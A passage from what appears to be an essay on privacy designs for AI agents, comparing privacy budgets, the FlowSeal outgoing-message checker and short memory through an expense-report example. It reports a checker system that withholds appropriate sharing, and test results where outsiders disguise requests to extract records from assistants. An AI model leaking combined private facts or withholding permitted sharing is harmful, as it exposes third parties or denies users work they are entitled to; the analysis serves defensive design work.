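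The protection weakens as the total ε grows. Suppose again that 5% of employees are looking for another job. With ε at 0.5 per answer, one answer can raise an observer's estimate for a given employee to at most 8%. Four answers, with a total ε of 2, can raise it to at most 28%. After 20 answers the limit is 99.9%, which gives almost no protection. A company that set a budget of 2 would have to stop after four calls.

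Differential privacy's guarantee doesn't fit the text that agents read. A tool that counts how many employees searched for "non-compete validity" can add or subtract a few at random and still be useful. But a calendar tool returns "Lunch with Jason M." if the entry exists and never returns it otherwise, and no finite ε allows for that difference. The tool could return wrong names and amounts some of the time, but then an agent couldn't rely on them to file an expense report. Bagdasarian and colleagues similarly object that the noise makes an agent less useful even in situations that don't call for it. Differential privacy also hides one person among many, whereas an assistant usually needs exact facts about one user.

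A company could still score each tool call and cap the total, but the total might not reflect what the calls reveal together. In the clinic example, the color card and the text message would each score zero, though together they reveal the diagnosis. The composition rule doesn't apply to them because it requires fresh randomness for each answer, and the clinic used the same random choice for both. A better method would score each call by what it adds to the earlier ones, as Gurung and colleagues did when they trained an agent to search the web discreetly. This gives a useful estimate but no guarantee.

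A cap on effort is easier to enforce and might limit profiling somewhat. In the tests by Paleka and colleagues, the agent answered fewer questions about a person when it had a smaller budget. If a provider capped the agent's budget for each named person, the profiles would be less detailed, but the agent could still build them.

### Checking what leaves

Another design lets the agent read freely but checks what it sends. In FlowSeal, a program outside the model intercepts every call that would write or share something. It allows messages to recipients the user has approved. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records the agent has read and returns only "safe" or "blocked". This model doesn't see the conversation, so an outsider can't manipulate it that way.

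Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal against outsiders who tried to obtain someone's records. When the outsider disguised the request as ordinary shared work, an assistant with detailed privacy instructions disclosed 52% of the sensitive items, while one with FlowSeal disclosed 0.5%. FlowSeal completed 72% of harmless tasks, close to the best alternative's 76%. A filter that checked outgoing messages without tracking what the agent had read blocked so much that it completed only 25%. FlowSeal ran 37% slower than an unprotected agent and cost about two cents more per run.

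FlowSeal was too cautious when sharing was appropriate. In tests where the person concerned was willing to consent, it shared 33% of the records it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the alternatives, mainly because it requested consent less often.

On the expense report, such a check could block the sentence about a job search, since the checker would have access to the search history and the contact card as well as the draft. It would also block the restaurant charge unless the employee had approved sharing it with the manager, so the approval has to specify the purpose as well as the recipient. Shim and colleagues acknowledge that someone could split a protected fact into pieces that each pass. If the pieces were spread over several messages, a checker could catch this only if it also had access to what the recipient had already received.

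### Shorter memory

Short retention reduces the number of pieces available at one time. If the assistant deletes its notes when the expense report is done, it can't combine this week's lunch with a search from next month. The evidence is indirect. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a model disclosed more when it could read every earlier conversation than when it used a memory system that sometimes lost a piece.

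People seem to want this kind of help. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) asked 116 people in the United States to rank nine ideas for privacy agents, and the top three were all for managing data that people had already shared.

Deleting an agent's notes does little if the agent can open the same mailbox again next month. A limit on how long it keeps notes therefore needs a matching limit on the dates of the records it can open. An assistant that handled taxi receipts one week at a time, and forgot each week before starting the next, would see one ride to an unfamiliar address but not that the ride happens every Tuesday. This is less convenient, because an assistant that forgets will ask the same questions again.

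### Where the designs help

All these designs are weaker against profiling, where the person who controls the agent wants the conclusion.

| Design | Disclosure by an assistant | Profiling of a third person | Leakage through queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-limited access | Yes, unless the task needs every piece | Little, since the profile is the task | Yes, for files the agent never opens |
| Separated sources | Yes, for combinations someone foresaw | Only if one company controls the sources | Yes, if private files close off web search |
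| Labels | Yes, if a piece or a named combination is protected | Little, since public pages carry no labels | Yes, if queries inherit the labels |
| PrivacyFlow | Yes, if it guesses what the recipient knows | Little | Possibly, with the search service as recipient |
| Inference control | Yes, for conclusions on a list | Yes, but only inside a managed database | Yes, for facts on a list |
| Budget | Rough limit only | Limits the depth of a profile | Limits the number of queries |
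| Outgoing check | Yes | Little, since the result goes to the user | Yes, if it covers queries |
| Short retention | Yes, for pieces found at different times | Little | Only if the search service also deletes |

Even a helpful design can't account for everything the recipient knows. Ashby and colleagues point out that many database researchers assumed a reader who knew only what was in the database, although real readers also use common knowledge and expertise. PrivacyFlow tries to address this by profiling recipients, but the profiles are still guesses. In one failure, the agent wrote only "medical hardship", but the recipient was a hospital that could look up the patient's records. A system could improve its profiles by collecting more about what recipients know, but this would reduce the recipients' own privacy.

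Any rule that depends on history also needs a point at which that history resets. *Multilateral Security* gives the example of an advertising copywriter who has worked for one oil company and may not work for another for a fixed period. That makes sense if the copywriter's knowledge goes out of date. But a manager's inbox keeps every report, so a privacy budget of 2 that resets each month allows 24 in a year. It would be better to reset the budget when a secret stops being sensitive, such as when the employee announces a new job, but the system would have to know the secret to do that.

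The checkers have the same problem, because a checker can't tell that a draft hints at a job search without working out that there may be one. FlowSeal limits the danger by having its checker return a single word without an explanation. The company could also delete the checker's reasoning or run the checker on the employee's own computer. A weaker model would be a poor solution, because it would miss conclusions that a clever recipient could draw.

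### A permission for the expense report

A permission built from these parts might look like this:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Prepare this week's expense report for the manager |
| Bank | Restaurant and travel charges from this week |
| Calendar | Entries at the time of a charge |
| Contacts | One question per lunch: is the guest a client? The tool answers only yes or no |
| Search history | Closed, whatever it contains, along with any notes based on it |
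| Report | Date, merchant, amount and business purpose, with no other text |
| Anything else the agent writes | Goes only to the employee |
| Final check | A separate model compares the draft with what the agent read and with earlier reports to the manager |
| Retention | The agent and the checker delete their notes once the employee approves the report |

The assistant finds the restaurant charge and the lunch with Jason M., and learns that Jason is not a client. It never sees the contact card, so it doesn't learn that Jason is a recruiter, which protects Jason as well as the employee. It can't tell whether the lunch was for business, so it asks the employee. If the employee says no, it leaves the lunch out, and the report has no space for a note about the omission. With this design, the employee has to answer one question, and the report lacks explanatory notes that some managers might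 find useful.

The permission relies most on the contact list's narrow answer and the report's fixed form, neither of which requires a model to recognize a secret. The final check is a backup for the business purpose, the one field where the assistant writes freely. I left out a numerical budget because nobody could say what the numbers meant, although the limit of one question per lunch partly serves the same purpose.

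For the taxi fares, the assistant would only need a tool that checks whether an address belongs to a client. It would then never learn that the Tuesday address is a cancer clinic, and the finance department would receive only a list of client trips. But if the employee paid for every ride with a company card, the department already has the Tuesday charges and can see which ones are missing from the claim.
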